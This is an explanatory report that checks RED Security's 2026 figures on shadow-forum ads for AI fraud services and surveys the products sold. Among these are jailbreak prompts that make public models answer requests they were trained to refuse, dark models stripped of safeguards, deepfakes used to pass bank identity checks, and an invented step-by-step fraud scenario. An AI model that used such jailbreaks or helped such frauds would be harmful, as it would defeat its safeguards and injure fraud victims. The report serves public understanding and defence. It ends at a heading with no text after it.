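# RED Security's finding that dark-web advertisements for AI fraud services tripled in a year

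## What did RED Security report?

On 24 November 2026, the Russian cybersecurity company RED Security reported that advertisements for ready-made AI services for fraud and cyberattacks had tripled in a year. The company counted them on shadow forums, online forums and marketplaces where people discuss and sell criminal goods and services. By the same count, these services now account for 34% of the forums' posts about attacks and fraud with AI. The figures describe what sellers offer and don't measure how many people buy the services, how many use them on victims or how much the victims lose.

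RED Security sells protection against cyberattacks to businesses. Kommersant's *Доля предложений нелегальных ИТ-услуг за год увеличилась с 44% до 52%* (2026), an October article about an earlier study by the company, notes that it belongs to the group of MTS, a large Russian telecoms operator. Grigory Pozdeev heads threat intelligence at RED Security's security operations centre, which monitors and responds to cyberattacks. Threat intelligence involves watching criminals' forums, tools and behaviour to warn the people they may attack. The company gains when customers take the threat seriously, which is a good reason to check exactly what it counted, though not to dismiss the count.

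Three outlets published the story on the same day. Bely (2026), *Теневой профит* ("Shadow Profit"), appeared first, in the national newspaper Izvestia at 00:01 Moscow time. Life.ru's *Мошенники освоили нейросети* (2026) ("Fraudsters Have Mastered Neural Networks") retold the Izvestia article at 13:20. The technology outlet CNews published RED Security's own release, *Red Security* (2026), at 15:00.

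Pozdeev told Life.ru that ready-made services automate the preparation of attacks and produce convincing content, "turning cyberfraud into a conveyor", or assembly line. He said these programs let criminals copy the way a victim's acquaintances, colleagues or bank write and speak, and that fake audio and video make the imitation more persuasive. Two days later, he commented on a second RED Security release, and Tretyak (2026), in *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* ("Deepfakes and Jailbreak"), reported a more sober assessment. Many of these attacks are rather primitive and fairly easy to detect. They are dangerous because companies face a stream of similar attempts and the attacker needs only one weak link, so the conveyor comparison is mainly a claim about volume.

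### Shadow forums and the "dark web"

Shadow forums look much like other internet forums, with members who open threads, answer one another and build reputations, and sellers who post offers. Radware's *From Hackers to Founders* (2026), a report by a network security company, describes how they grew from a small community of amateur hackers into large marketplaces where less skilled people buy from more skilled ones. Interpol and local authorities have taken down many of these forums, but many return at a new address with better security and a more focused membership.

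In *The Ever-Evolving Threat of the Russian-Speaking Cybercriminal Underground*, the security company Trend Micro describes how Russian-speaking criminals vet newcomers because they fear police infiltration. They may expect an applicant to use the right slang or prove a past crime. Some forums also use culturally specific CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep out automated visitors. Anyone counting advertisements on such a forum has to pass the same checks.

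News reports often call all of this the "dark web" or "darknet". Strictly, the dark web consists of sites that can be reached only with special software. The best known is the Tor network, which passes traffic through a chain of relays so that the site and the visitor do not learn each other's network address. Some shadow forums are on the dark web, but others have ordinary web addresses, and much of the trade takes place on messaging apps. BI.ZONE, another security company, examined more than 7,400 posts for *Threat Zone 2026*, its study of how criminals use AI. The posts came from underground forums and from channels on Telegram, an app that anyone can install on a phone.

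RED Security uses the terms loosely too. In July it published a study of almost 80,000 advertisements, which CNews' *RED Security SOC* (2026) covered using "darknet" in the headline and "shadow resources" in the text. In November the company wrote of "shadow hacker forums", and Izvestia put "darknet" in its subtitle. None of these terms identifies the sites the company searched, so "dark-web advertisements" is best taken as shorthand for advertisements on criminal forums, wherever those forums are.

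### Cybercrime as a service

Few fraudsters make everything they need. Under a business model called cybercrime-as-a-service, criminals rent tools, data and support from specialists. The contents list of Trend Micro's *Appendix*, a catalogue of offers in the Russian-speaking underground, includes SIM cards, the rental of botnets (networks of infected devices, in this case phones), the opening of fraudulent accounts at financial institutions, and kits for getting past the remote checks that banks and exchanges use to confirm a customer's identity.

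RED Security's own studies show that much of this trade is not specific to AI. In its July sample, leaked databases made up 47% of the advertisements, hacked accounts 18% and malicious software 14%. A separate study, which CNews' *RED Security SOC* (2026) carried in early November, covered what the company calls grey services. These include manipulating search results, writing fake reviews and renting out "warmed-up" accounts, which have enough history to look genuine. Grey services rose from 39% of commercial advertisements on the forums at the start of 2026 to 52% in September. RED Security notes that the law does not directly forbid them but that they often form part of a fraud, such as when fake comments promote a fake website.

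Suppose a fraudster wants to pose as an online shop's support desk. One seller supplies a leaked list of customers and their purchases, another rents out an account that looks established, and a third provides a bank account to receive the money. The fraudster still has to write convincingly to each customer and keep the conversation going when the customer replies. Sellers of AI services are offering to take over this work. Leaked data makes their offer more valuable because, as Life.ru points out, a message that mentions the recipient's employer or a recent purchase is far more believable than a mass mailing.

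### From prompts to products

According to RED Security's release, sellers on shadow forums used to offer scattered prompts and instructions for "unlocking" AI models, but during 2026 they moved towards finished commercial services. The company calls these ready-made AI services and describes them as AI interfaces, subscriptions or sets of functions put together for a particular task. According to Life.ru, about 40% of the offers in the study were dark models (language models without the usual safeguards), and another 40% or so were separate tools for phishing, stealing bank card data, gathering information and finding vulnerabilities in computer systems.

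A ready-made service leaves the buyer with much less to do than a jailbreak prompt or a set of instructions. A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a public AI model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The buyer has to find a model on which it works, notice when the developer has blocked it, look for a replacement, and turn the model's answers into something usable. A set of instructions leaves the buyer with even more to do, because it only explains the steps. The seller of a ready-made service chooses the model, keeps it answering and builds the interface, so the buyer only has to pay and log in.

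The technology in the package isn't necessarily newer. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that criminals still rely on commercial AI platforms, which they exploit with increasingly sophisticated prompts and by abusing the access that providers sell to software developers. A subscription may well include the kind of jailbreak prompt that forum members used to sell on its own, in which case the customer is paying for convenience.

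RED Security concludes that the change significantly reduces the technical skill needed to enter crime and makes schemes easier to repeat on a large scale. The reasoning is sound for the technical work if the products do what the advertisements promise, because buyers no longer have to write code or devise a working prompt. But a fraudster also needs victims' details and a way to collect the money, which a subscription to a language model doesn't provide. Other sellers on the same forums supply these, so the new products matter more as an addition to an existing trade than they would by themselves.

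To explain why sellers are moving to packaged products now, Ashot Oganesyan, an expert cited by Life.ru, points to hardware that can run AI models on ordinary personal devices and to the growing number of models with their safety filters removed. Someone who can run and alter a model at home can add an interface and charge for access without depending on a provider that may close the account.

The American security company Rapid7 had described a similar development five months earlier in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). Its researchers reported that the criminal market had moved beyond the early hype about "malicious chatbots" and that attackers were increasingly using AI to speed up routine tasks, such as drafting phishing lures. Attackers had not adopted fully autonomous hacking systems as expected. This agrees with Pozdeev's conveyor, in which people still run the fraud and the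 software makes each step quicker.

### What the 34% is a share of

RED Security and Izvestia both put the share of ready-made services at 34%, but they described it as a share of different things. RED Security's release gives it as the share among posts about attacks and fraud with AI. The summary of Izvestia's article gives it as the share "among offers on shadow hacker forums", with no mention of AI.

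| Where the figure appeared on 24 November | Time | What the 34% is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Bely, summary in Izvestia | 00:01 | offers on shadow hacker forums |
| Life.ru | 13:20 | advertisements connected with the criminal use of neural networks |
| CNews, headline | 15:00 | advertisements about AI on shadow forums |
| CNews, text of the release | 15:00 | posts about attacks and fraud with AI |

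Life.ru took its data from Izvestia but limited the figure to AI. The most likely explanation is that Izvestia had the correct base and an editor dropped it when shortening the story to a summary. The omission matters because search engines and social networks often display the summary without the article.

The difference in wording also changes the size of the finding. Suppose a forum has 10,000 offers, of which 500 concern crime with AI. Under the release's wording, 170 of those 500 would be for ready-made AI services, or 1.7% of all offers on the forum. Under the Izvestia summary's wording, there would be 3,400 offers for such services.

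The 34% figure for ready-made AI services is a share of the AI trade, which is one part of a much larger market. RED Security's earlier studies make it very hard to believe that the figure is a share of the whole market. Leaked databases, hacked accounts and malicious software made up 79% of the July sample, leaving 21% for everything else, including trade in stolen card data. To reach 34% of that sample, ready-made AI services would have to account for all of the remaining 21% and nearly all of the malicious software category. In the September study, grey services made up 52%, so ready-made AI services would have to account for about seven tenths of all the other commercial advertisements. The July and September percentages add up to well over 100, so the two studies cannot share a single set of categories and neither can be compared exactly with November's figures, but both support the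 narrower reading of the 34%.

The wording also varies in smaller ways. CNews uses "advertisements" in its headline but "posts" in the text. A forum post can be a question, a complaint or a review, so a share of posts is not necessarily a share of advertisements. Kommersant called the grey services "illegal" in its October headline, although RED Security had said that the law does not directly forbid them.

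A more serious change appeared in coverage of the second release. CNews' *RED Security* (2026) reported that offers of AI tools for all kinds of attacks and fraud had grown about fivefold in a year, but Tretyak, citing the news site Gazeta.ru, reported a fivefold rise in demand. Pozdeev may have encouraged this reading, since Tretyak also cites Pozdeev's explanation of the "mass demand" for such tools. But the company had counted advertisements, and several sellers can advertise the same product for months without finding a customer. To measure demand, researchers would need evidence of purchases, such as payments or numbers of paying subscribers.

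## What exactly tripled, and how sound is the count?

The number of advertisements for ready-made AI services tripled, according to the release that CNews published on 24 November. Their share of the AI trade is now 34%, but that is an increase only if the rest of the trade grew more slowly.

Three days later CNews published the second release, which covered the whole trade. RED Security's threat intelligence team reported that advertisements for AI tools for attacks and fraud had risen about fivefold in a year. The team had analysed more than 700,000 advertisements posted on shadow forums between October 2025 and October 2026. Both figures came from the same company in the same week, but they are hard to reconcile with its account of how the market has changed.

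### Threefold, fivefold and 34%

If the whole trade grew faster than ready-made services did, their share of it must have fallen. The share a year earlier follows from the three published figures:

34% × 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 57%

The table applies this to a hypothetical market that had 1,000 AI advertisements a year ago. It also shows the result if RED Security had meant that the share tripled, not the number.

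| Advertisements for | A year ago, if the number tripled | A year ago, if the share tripled | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made AI services | 567 | 113 | 1,700 |
| All other AI offers | 433 | 887 | 3,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

If the number tripled, all other AI offers grew 7.6-fold, from 433 to 3,300. These include the loose prompts and instructions that sellers were supposedly abandoning. Rounding doesn't resolve this, because even if "about fivefold" meant 4.5 and "threefold" meant 3.5, the tripled category's share of all offers would still have fallen from 44% to today's 34%.

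The reported shift from prompts to services could still be real in a narrower sense, if prompts grew more slowly than ready-made services. The second release puts jailbreak prompts at 22%, or 1,100 of the 5,000 advertisements in the invented market. For that slower growth to be true, there must have been at least 367 advertisements for prompts a year ago. That leaves at most 66 for every other kind of AI offer, and those would have had to grow 33-fold to 2,200. This is possible if some new kind of product suddenly took off, but it seems unlikely.

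RED Security probably meant that the number of advertisements tripled, not the share. Its release refers to the number, Life.ru repeated this, and Izvestia reported in its headline that the black market now had three times as many AI products for fraudsters. A tripled share, from about 11% to 34%, would fit the reported shift very well. But the number of advertisements for ready-made services would then have risen fifteenfold, and a company with that result would hardly have reported a threefold rise.

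Journalists do confuse growth in a share with growth in a number, as they did with another company's figures in October. Positive Technologies (2026), in *ИИ-агенты стали в пять раз чаще искать способы взлома российских сайтов* ("AI Agents Search for Ways to Hack Russian Sites Five Times as Often"), reported on traffic that its cloud service for protecting web applications had flagged as showing signs of AI. These events rose from 19 million to 31 million in a quarter, and the share that were attempts to exploit a vulnerability rose from 1.1% to 5.6%. The number of attempts therefore rose roughly eightfold, from about 209,000 to about 1.7 million. But Karymova (2026), in *Число кибератак с использованием ИИ выросло в пять раз за три месяца* ("Number of Cyberattacks Using AI Rises Fivefold in Three Months"), for the broadcaster Vesti, understated the growth by reporting that the number of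 attacks had risen fivefold. She also described the 5.6% as a share of all network threats, although it was a share of the 31 million AI events.

### Could both figures be right?

The two releases may measure different things. The 34% is a share of posts, while the second release counts advertisements, and posts other than offers may have grown more slowly. If all posts about crime with AI had doubled, the share of ready-made services among them would have risen from 23% to 34%. But this would not support the reported shift, because RED Security described a change in what sellers offer, and among offers, a type that tripled would still have shrunk relative to one that grew fivefold.

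The categories probably differ as well. In the first study, dark models and separate tools each made up about 40% of the offers, while in the second, deepfakes made up 25% and jailbreak prompts 22%. The four shares add up to about 127%, so they cannot be separate parts of one whole. Most likely, the first study's shares cover only ready-made services and the second's cover all AI offers. But according to Izvestia's summary, ready-made services also make deepfakes, so a subscription to a deepfake program could belong to a category in each study.

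Differences in the periods compared could account for the whole gap between threefold and fivefold. The second study's sample covers only October 2025 to October 2026, so if the team used no other data, it must have compared the end of that period with the beginning. The first study may have compared one full year with the previous one. If sellers placed 100 AI advertisements a month until October 2025, and the monthly number then rose steadily to 500 by October 2026, the last month would have five times as many as the first. The average over the year would be about 300 a month, which is only three times the previous year's. The same set of advertisements can therefore give both figures. If this explains the gap, ready-made services would have grown as fast as the rest of the trade, and there would have been no shift towards them.

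The published wording means that the number of advertisements could have tripled, but then either their share fell or the two figures cover different periods or categories. The second explanation seems more likely, since one team would probably notice if its two releases contradicted each other so directly. But in that case the figures cannot be combined, and the second release does not support the shift that the first one describes.

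### The missing baseline

To check either multiple, a reader needs the number of AI advertisements in at least one of the two years. The 700,000 figure is too large to be that number. CNews gives the shares for deepfakes and jailbreak prompts as shares of "the total number of advertisements", which would mean 329,000 advertisements for these two products alone. BI.ZONE based its whole study of criminal uses of AI on about 7,400 posts. In RED Security's own July study, only 21% of advertisements fell outside the three largest categories. The 700,000 must therefore be the total the team searched, and the percentages must refer to the AI advertisements within it. Tretyak, who also reported on the second release, gives the multiple, the percentages and the total searched, but not the number of AI advertisements.

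That number matters because a small market can triple easily. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) notes that before 2025 the subject came up only in isolated posts, so the count may have started from a low level. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports an extreme example from Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Halcyon found 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. This 39-fold rise is so large mostly because the count started at only 38.

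Chance also affects small counts more than large ones. Suppose a team finds 20 advertisements in one year and 60 in the next, and that each appeared independently. The usual 95% range for the underlying growth would run from about 1.8-fold to 5-fold. With 2,000 and 6,000, it would run from about 2.9-fold to 3.2-fold. Real advertisements aren't independent, because one busy seller can place many of them, so the true uncertainty is larger in both cases.

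### How a count can grow when the trade does not

Counting advertisements takes several steps, and each can inflate the apparent growth. RED Security's headline figures come without a description of these steps, so this section explains how such counts generally work and where they can go wrong.

To collect the posts, a threat intelligence team chooses forums, obtains accounts on them and runs software that copies what members write. If the team gets into a large forum halfway through the year, its count rises even though the sellers were already there. The count also changes when sellers move between platforms. In October, Kommersant quoted Anatoly Peskovsky of the security company Informzashchita as saying that shadow forums had suffered heavy blows in the past year and a half, from shutdowns to the arrest of alleged administrators. Meanwhile, Telegram's average share across seven categories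 of criminal discussion rose from 28% in 2025 to 45% in the first five months of 2026.

If criminals wrote 1,000 posts in each period, divided between forums and Telegram in these proportions, a team that watched only Telegram would see posts rise 61%, from 280 to 450. A team that watched only forums would see them fall 24%, from 720 to 550. A team that started with forums and added Telegram in the second period would report growth of 39%, although the total had not changed.

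Next, the team removes duplicates. Sellers repost their ads for ordinary commercial reasons, and forum closures make them do so more often. Radware found that many closed forums reopen at a new address, where sellers may have to post everything again.

A simple count of advertisements can triple while the number of services stays the same. For example, a hypothetical seller rents out a chatbot that writes phishing messages and has one advertisement on one forum in October 2025. The forum closes in the spring, and he posts the same offer on two smaller forums and in a Telegram channel. By October 2026, the count has risen from one to three. If two resellers then copy his text and add their own contact details, it rises to five. All five advertise the same chatbot, which may have no more customers than before.

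Software can easily find identical advertisements, but it will miss a repeat if the seller has changed the price, translated the text or taken a new name. Rules strict enough to catch these repeats may also merge advertisements from rival sellers who describe similar products in nearly the same words, which hides real growth. The best check is to count sellers and products as well as advertisements, because reposting increases only the number of advertisements.

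Advertisements can even multiply because business is bad, since a seller who can't find customers may post every week, while one with plenty of regulars has little need to advertise. This is another reason to reject the version of the second release in which "demand" rose fivefold. Kommersant also inferred demand from advertisements when it attributed the "demand" for grey services to stricter checks by online platforms, although the study behind its article had counted advertisements. Prices would help to distinguish growing supply from growing demand. If prices fall as advertisements multiply, supply has probably grown faster than demand, and if prices hold or rise, demand is probably keeping up.

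After removing duplicates, the team has to find the AI advertisements, usually by searching for keywords. Because AI is fashionable, a seller may start calling a bulk-messaging program an "AI mailing service" after adding a chatbot, or after only rewriting the advertisement. The count then goes up, though nobody has begun to sell anything new. It also goes up if the team adds newly popular product names to its keyword list but doesn't search the older posts again with the longer list.

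Even a good filter can return a large share of false finds when the advertisements it is meant to find are rare. Suppose 7,000 of the 700,000 advertisements, or 1%, concern AI. A filter that wrongly picks out one in 200 of the others would add almost 3,500 false finds, so about a third of its results would have nothing to do with AI. If the number of false finds stayed the same from year to year, growth would look smaller than it was. The problem is more serious if ordinary sellers start using the word "AI", because false finds then increase as the word becomes more popular.

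The count also depends on what analysts classify as a ready-made service. RED Security's definition clearly excludes a text file of jailbreak prompts and includes a website with a monthly fee. But many sellers might offer a collection of prompts through a Telegram bot, with updates for a month, which one analyst could file under prompts and another under services. If the team drew up its categories in 2026 with current products in mind, older advertisements may fit them less well, and the growth of ready-made services would look larger than it was.

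The growth rate can also depend on how thoroughly a team checks what it finds. Bevza (2026), in *Как хакеры используют искусственный интеллект* ("How Hackers Use Artificial Intelligence"), an article for the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported figures from the security company Solar for the first half of 2026. Solar's monitoring centre recorded 742,000 suspected incidents at Russian companies, 40% more than a year earlier, while confirmed incidents rose 17% to just over 17,000. An advertisement is closer to a suspected incident than a confirmed one, since somebody would have to buy the product to confirm that it exists.

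The last step is to compare two periods, and the result depends on which months the team chooses. Kommersant notes that demand for attacks varies with the season, citing a wave of attacks on Russian online education services at the start of the school year. Comparing September with July could therefore show growth that disappears by winter. Comparing the same month in two different years avoids this, but one unusual month can still distort the result.

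A count can be too low if sellers use slang missing from the keyword list or move to private channels that the team can't enter. If the police pressure that Peskovsky described has driven the more careful sellers into those channels, the true growth could be higher than RED Security's figure. It is unknown whether the figure is too high or too low overall, but reposting, fashion and a low starting point all raise it, and all three are likely in a new market on unstable forums.

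### RED Security's other counts

The two AI releases were part of a series, and the sample sizes are as hard to reconcile as the categories. The July study that CNews covered used almost 80,000 advertisements, the study of grey services used almost 300,000 from January to September 2026, and the second AI study used more than 700,000.

Almost 300,000 advertisements in nine months is about 33,000 a month. The second AI study covers the same nine months plus October to December 2025 and October 2026. To reach that study's total of 700,000, those four months would need about 100,000 advertisements each, three times the rate of the other nine. Part of the gap may be real, because according to Kommersant, RED Security estimates that the total number of advertisements on shadow forums had fallen by nearly half in a year. But even if each of the last three months of 2025 had twice as many advertisements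 as an average month in 2026, the total would reach only about 530,000. The company probably searched more forums for the AI study or removed fewer duplicates.

The two percentages also have different bases. The 47% for leaked databases is a share of all advertisements in the July study, while CNews gives the 52% for grey services as a share of commercial advertisements. A team could reasonably leave many leaked databases out of a commercial count, because forum members sometimes give away stolen data to build a reputation. Hacked accounts in the July study may also overlap with the "warmed-up" accounts among the grey services. With enough such differences, both percentages could be correct, but a reader couldn't use one to check the other.

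Grey services' share rose from 44% to 52% in a year, but the total number of advertisements fell. In a market that shrank from 100 advertisements to 50, for example, the number for grey services would fall from 44 to 26. If commercial advertisements shrank as much as the rest, offers for grey services dropped by about two fifths. Their share was 39% in early 2026, so it fell before it rose, and the increase looks much steeper measured from January than from the previous September.

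The fall in total advertisements lends some support to RED Security's AI figures, because the total should have risen if the company had simply collected more of everything. If AI offers rose fivefold while all advertisements fell by half, AI's share of advertisements rose tenfold, which would be a large change even if reposting and fashion explained much of it. This holds only if the team drew both figures from a similar set of forums, and the difference in sample sizes gives some reason to doubt that.

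### The company's interest and its access

RED Security's commercial interest can affect what it publishes as well as how it counts. Between late July and late November it released at least four studies of shadow forums, each with a striking figure suited to a headline. A company that tracks dozens of categories will find that some have tripled in almost any year. It has little reason to publicize those that stayed flat, so even an accurate figure can mislead.

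But the same commercial work gives the company access that few outsiders have. Its analysts need accounts that forum members trust, knowledge of criminals' slang and software that follows many sites at once, and paying customers make it possible to maintain all this for years. Those customers also give the company a reason to be accurate, since a business that buys warnings about threats will notice if they keep turning out to be wrong. Some of what RED Security has published is not alarming, including its estimate that forum advertisements had nearly halved and Pozdeev's remark that many of the attacks are primitive.

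The company also has a good reason to keep some of its methods secret. If it named the forums, their administrators could look for its accounts and remove them. But it could publish the number of AI advertisements in each year, the number of different sellers, the dates of the two periods and the rule for removing duplicates. These details wouldn't help an administrator find an analyst, and they would resolve most of the doubts about the threefold and fivefold figures.

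Other companies' counts of ransomware victims show why absolute numbers are useful for judging a reported increase. Bevza reports that Forescout counted 4,544 claimed attacks, up 25% in a year, while Flashpoint counted 6,256 posts about victims, up 45%. He attributes the difference to their methods. Because both companies gave totals, a reader can work out that the previous year's counts were about 3,600 and 4,300, so Flashpoint's was already higher. Together, the counts are good evidence that attacks rose, but not of how much.

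## What is being sold, and what does each product do in a fraud?

RED Security names four main kinds of AI product in its releases. Dark models and single-task tools are the leading products in the first study, while deepfakes and jailbreak prompts lead in the second. A fraudster may use several against the same victim, along with older goods such as leaked data and bank accounts.

### The products and their shares

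Dark models made up about 40% of the offers in the first study. Life.ru also counts systems made specially for illegal purposes as dark models. Customers use a dark model much like an ordinary chatbot, except that it is supposed to write a scam on request. One such product, FraudGPT, appeared in mid-2023 and has lasted unusually long. Rapid7 found that most FraudGPT buyers use it as an assistant for the whole fraud rather than for complex malicious software. It helps them design imitation web pages, collect details about targets, and write messages and scripts.

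Another 40% or so were separate tools, such as those for phishing (messages that pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or data). *Weaponized AI*, a report on the criminal market by the security company Group-IB, describes a Spanish-speaking group that sold phishing kits for $150 to $900. The kits imitated more than 36 banks, government agencies and other organisations. For $500 a month, customers also received an Android program that intercepted the one-time codes banks send to confirm a login. Tools that find vulnerabilities mostly suit people who want to break into companies, rather than fraudsters. The data these intruders steal may later reach a fraudster through another seller.

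Deepfakes, which are synthetic video, images or voices that imitate real people, made up 25% of the advertisements in the second study. Offers on this market range from a single doctored photograph to software that changes a face during a live call.

Jailbreak prompts made up 22%. According to Tretyak, buyers most often want them for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, because they consider it a fairly easy and cheap target. But Group-IB counted 251 posts about jailbreaks for ChatGPT and other OpenAI models in posts from January 2021 to September 2025, and no more than 58 for any other group of models. The difference may be because ChatGPT had been public for two years before DeepSeek became widely known.

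A prompt is text, so anyone who buys one can post it for others to use. More than 77% of the posts BI.ZONE examined were about getting around the restrictions on public models, and forum members shared instructions and ready-to-use prompts. RED Security's 22% covers only advertisements, so it probably understates interest in jailbreaks.

The other 53% of the advertisements in the second study have no published breakdown. Tretyak mentions tools for carding (trading and using stolen payment card data), for evading banks' anti-fraud systems, and for phishing and spam, as well as dark models called "crime GPT".

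Some products do not appear in RED Security's published lists. One is stolen accounts for legitimate AI services, which Rapid7 considers an overlooked market. The buyer uses a mainstream model under someone else's name, and the account's owner may have to pay for it. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* covers an academic study of the underground by the criminologist Benoît Dupont and colleagues. They found sellers who offered to run language models for clients who lacked the equipment, and others who advertised automated calling systems that handle the conversation with the victim.

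### What the 40% is a share of

Life.ru reports that ready-made services make up 34% of advertisements connected with the criminal use of neural networks, and that dark models make up 40% of "the offers studied". That phrase could refer to all AI offers or only to ready-made services. If every dark model counts as a ready-made service, the two percentages cannot be shares of the same total, because there would be more dark models than ready-made services.

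The article's wording suggests that the 40% figure for dark models is a share of ready-made services, not of all AI advertisements. The article has just called these services "such offers", and it uses the same Russian word for "the offers studied", but it uses the word for "advertisements" when describing the wider market. If so, dark models are 40% of the 34% of AI advertisements that offer ready-made services, or about 14% of AI advertisements, and separate tools are another 14%.

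The second release supports this reading. CNews lists deepfakes and jailbreak prompts as the most common categories in that release, so dark models must have had a share below 22%, which is consistent with 14% but not with 40%. This isn't proof, because the two studies may have sorted advertisements differently. Still, anyone who quotes the 40% figure should not present it as dark models' share of all criminal AI offers.

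### From a leaked record to a payment

An invented example shows what these products do. Fraudsters want an accountant at a medium-sized company to believe that her director urgently needs her to make a payment.

The fraudsters begin with a leaked database that contains an accountant's name, employer and telephone number. Such data is easy to find on shadow forums. An ordinary capable model can then do much of the reading. Rapid7 notes that a model can summarise large sets of stolen documents, pick out the valuable material and extract details about particular victims. Somebody still has to steal or buy the data and check that it is current, because an old database may lead the fraudsters to an accountant who left last year.

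Next, they write to her in the director's name. A language model can draft the message in fluent Russian, mention a real supplier and, if the stolen files include some of the director's emails, imitate his style. It can then do the same for hundreds of accountants at other companies. AI replaces the writer and, if the fraudsters work abroad, the translator. Group-IB also found at least three tools that keep changing the text, images or code of mass emails so that spam filters are less likely to recognise them. People still choose the story, obtain the sending accounts and decide which replies to pursue.

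The accountant is suspicious and asks the director to call. An imitated voice or face is most useful at this point. According to Trend Micro, criminals can make a convincing voice clone from a few seconds of audio, which they can take from a social media video or a voicemail greeting. In a case that Group-IB recounts, a finance worker in Hong Kong doubted a message about a secret transaction until he joined a video call with what looked like several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, and he transferred $25 million.

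A live conversation is harder to automate than a message, because the victim can ask about anything. In June 2025 Group-IB uncovered a scam call centre whose software transcribed each conversation as it happened and suggested replies to the human operator. These suggestions replaced some of the help an experienced colleague would give, so a less skilled operator could handle a difficult call. The platform could also produce synthetic voices for outgoing calls and track each operator's performance. Its main targets were users of cryptocurrency exchanges. According to their sellers, the automated systems in Dupont's study go further and talk to the victim themselves.

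The accountant agrees to pay, and the fraudsters give her the details of an account, which they must have arranged beforehand in a name that doesn't lead to them. If they opened it remotely, they had to pass the bank's identity check, and may have done so with a stolen or forged document and a deepfake of the person it shows. The deepfake replaces an accomplice who would otherwise have to show his own face. Someone still has to obtain the document, operate the software and try again when the bank refuses.

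Finally, the fraudsters must move the money before the accountant talks to her real director and the bank freezes the account. They may send it through several other accounts, convert it into cryptocurrency or withdraw it as cash. Tools for evading anti-fraud systems may help make the transfers look ordinary, but none of the four main product types moves the money. For that, fraudsters often rely on money mules, people who lend their accounts or collect cash for a fee. A better language model doesn't stop a mule from keeping the money, losing his nerve or leading the police to the others.

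### Why deepfake sellers target identity checks

When customers open an account remotely, they typically photograph an identity document and then show their face to the camera so that the bank can compare the two. This is part of the "know your customer" (KYC) procedure, which is also meant to prevent money laundering. According to CNews, a significant part of the deepfake advertising in RED Security's second study was for forged documents and ways to get past such checks at banks, other financial services and exchanges.

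Fraudsters of almost every kind need accounts, not just those who run the best-known deepfake frauds, which involve a false relative or a false boss. Rapid7 lists money laundering, romance scams, investment fraud, payment abuse and account resale among the uses for fraudulently opened accounts. A seller who can get people through identity checks can therefore serve customers who never use AI to deceive a victim. Those customers also have to come back, because a bank may close an account after the first complaint.

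An identity check is also more predictable than a person. A bank puts many applicants through the same steps, so a method that works once may work again until the bank changes the check. In the invented fraud, the false director must sound right to someone who speaks to the real director every day and may ask about yesterday's meeting. A bank has usually never seen the applicant, so the face on the screen only has to match the document and look like a live person's.

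Banks could make identity checks stricter, but this would also inconvenience or turn away genuine customers. Trend Micro says the attacks exploit this conflict between convenience and security. It found specialised services on underground forums that offer to defeat identity checks and provide tutorials and customer support.

An identity check also lets the attacker try many times. Group-IB helped one financial institution identify 8,065 attempts to use deepfake photographs to pass its identity check for loan applications. It also detected 5,702 fraudulent accounts and identified 88 devices. The report dates all the attempts to January through August 2025 but also places 1,618 of them in the last four months of 2024, so the total probably covers a full year.

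If those 88 devices made all the attempts, they made an average of about 92 each. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 92 times would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a bank that recognises a device can block it, but the calculation shows why a poor deepfake can still be worth buying. These applicants wanted loans, so they could take money from the lender without deceiving any other victim.

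### What the products cost

Prices vary widely, partly because sellers use similar names for very different products. In June 2026, BI.ZONE found dark models offered for free and by subscription at $6 to $990 a month. In December, CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) ("Novice Attackers Are Sold Ordinary Neural Networks as Hacking Software") put ordinary subscriptions to AI services for attackers at $20 to $50 a month. SecurityLab's *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (2026) ("Hackers Fell for a Scam Too") cited a study by Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg that found prices of $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models that sellers pass off as special hacking AI.

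| Product | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Dark model, all subscriptions | $6–$990 a month | BI.ZONE |
| AI service for attackers, ordinary subscription | $20–$50 a month | CNews |
| Dark model on the seller's own servers | $30–$200 a month | Group-IB |
| General-purpose model posing as hacking AI | $60–$700 | SecurityLab |
| Jailbreak instructions | $30 once | Group-IB |
| False identity with photographs and documents | $5–$15 once | Group-IB |
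| Finished deepfake photograph or video | $10–$50 | Group-IB |
| Mass email tool | $50–$1,000 | Group-IB |
| Calling platform with synthetic voices | $1,000–$3,000 | Group-IB |
| Live face-swapping software | $1,000–$10,000 | Group-IB |

Rapid7 warns that these asking prices are only a rough guide, because police action, fraud among criminals and constant rebranding keep changing them. The ranges also come from different periods, so the table can't show whether prices are rising or falling. Trend Micro reports that deepfake costs have dropped sharply and that some services are now free.

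BI.ZONE considers dark models comparable in price to public ones. In 2025, a standard individual subscription to ChatGPT or Claude cost about $20 a month, and the most expensive cost $200. The ordinary criminal subscriptions that CNews describes therefore cost one to two and a half times as much as a standard plan. Trend Micro examined a dark model named Xanthorox that cost $300 a month, more than the top individual plan for either ChatGPT or Claude.

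Sellers promise a model that won't refuse requests, and privacy from legitimate providers that might keep records or close the account. The model isn't necessarily better. The promise of privacy is doubtful, since Help Net Security reports that forum members worried that such services were logging their activity or secretly collecting data. A legitimate subscription may also be enough for much of the work, because a request to translate a polite letter about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice exists.

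Group-IB's comparison of criminal AI prices to a Netflix subscription fits only the cheap end of the market. At the lowest prices Group-IB gives, a dark model, a false identity and a deepfake photograph cost $45 for the first month. Adding the cheapest calling platform and live face-swapping software raises the total to $2,045. Voice cloning alone costs less than $10 a month, but a calling platform also includes the telephone system, scripts and tools for managing a team. Group-IB found that most customers for live face-swapping are large scam operations. A beginner can afford text, still images and a cloned voice message, but large-scale live impersonation remains an investment for organised groups.

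The sellers may not earn much either. Positive Technologies analysed the leaked source code of one service with more than 4,000 registered users, but SecurityLab reports that only about 200 of them had bought access. If each paid once, at a price within the study's range, the service took in between $12,000 and $140,000. That can still be worthwhile for a seller who disguises somebody else's model instead of training one.

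### Why the cost of an attempt matters

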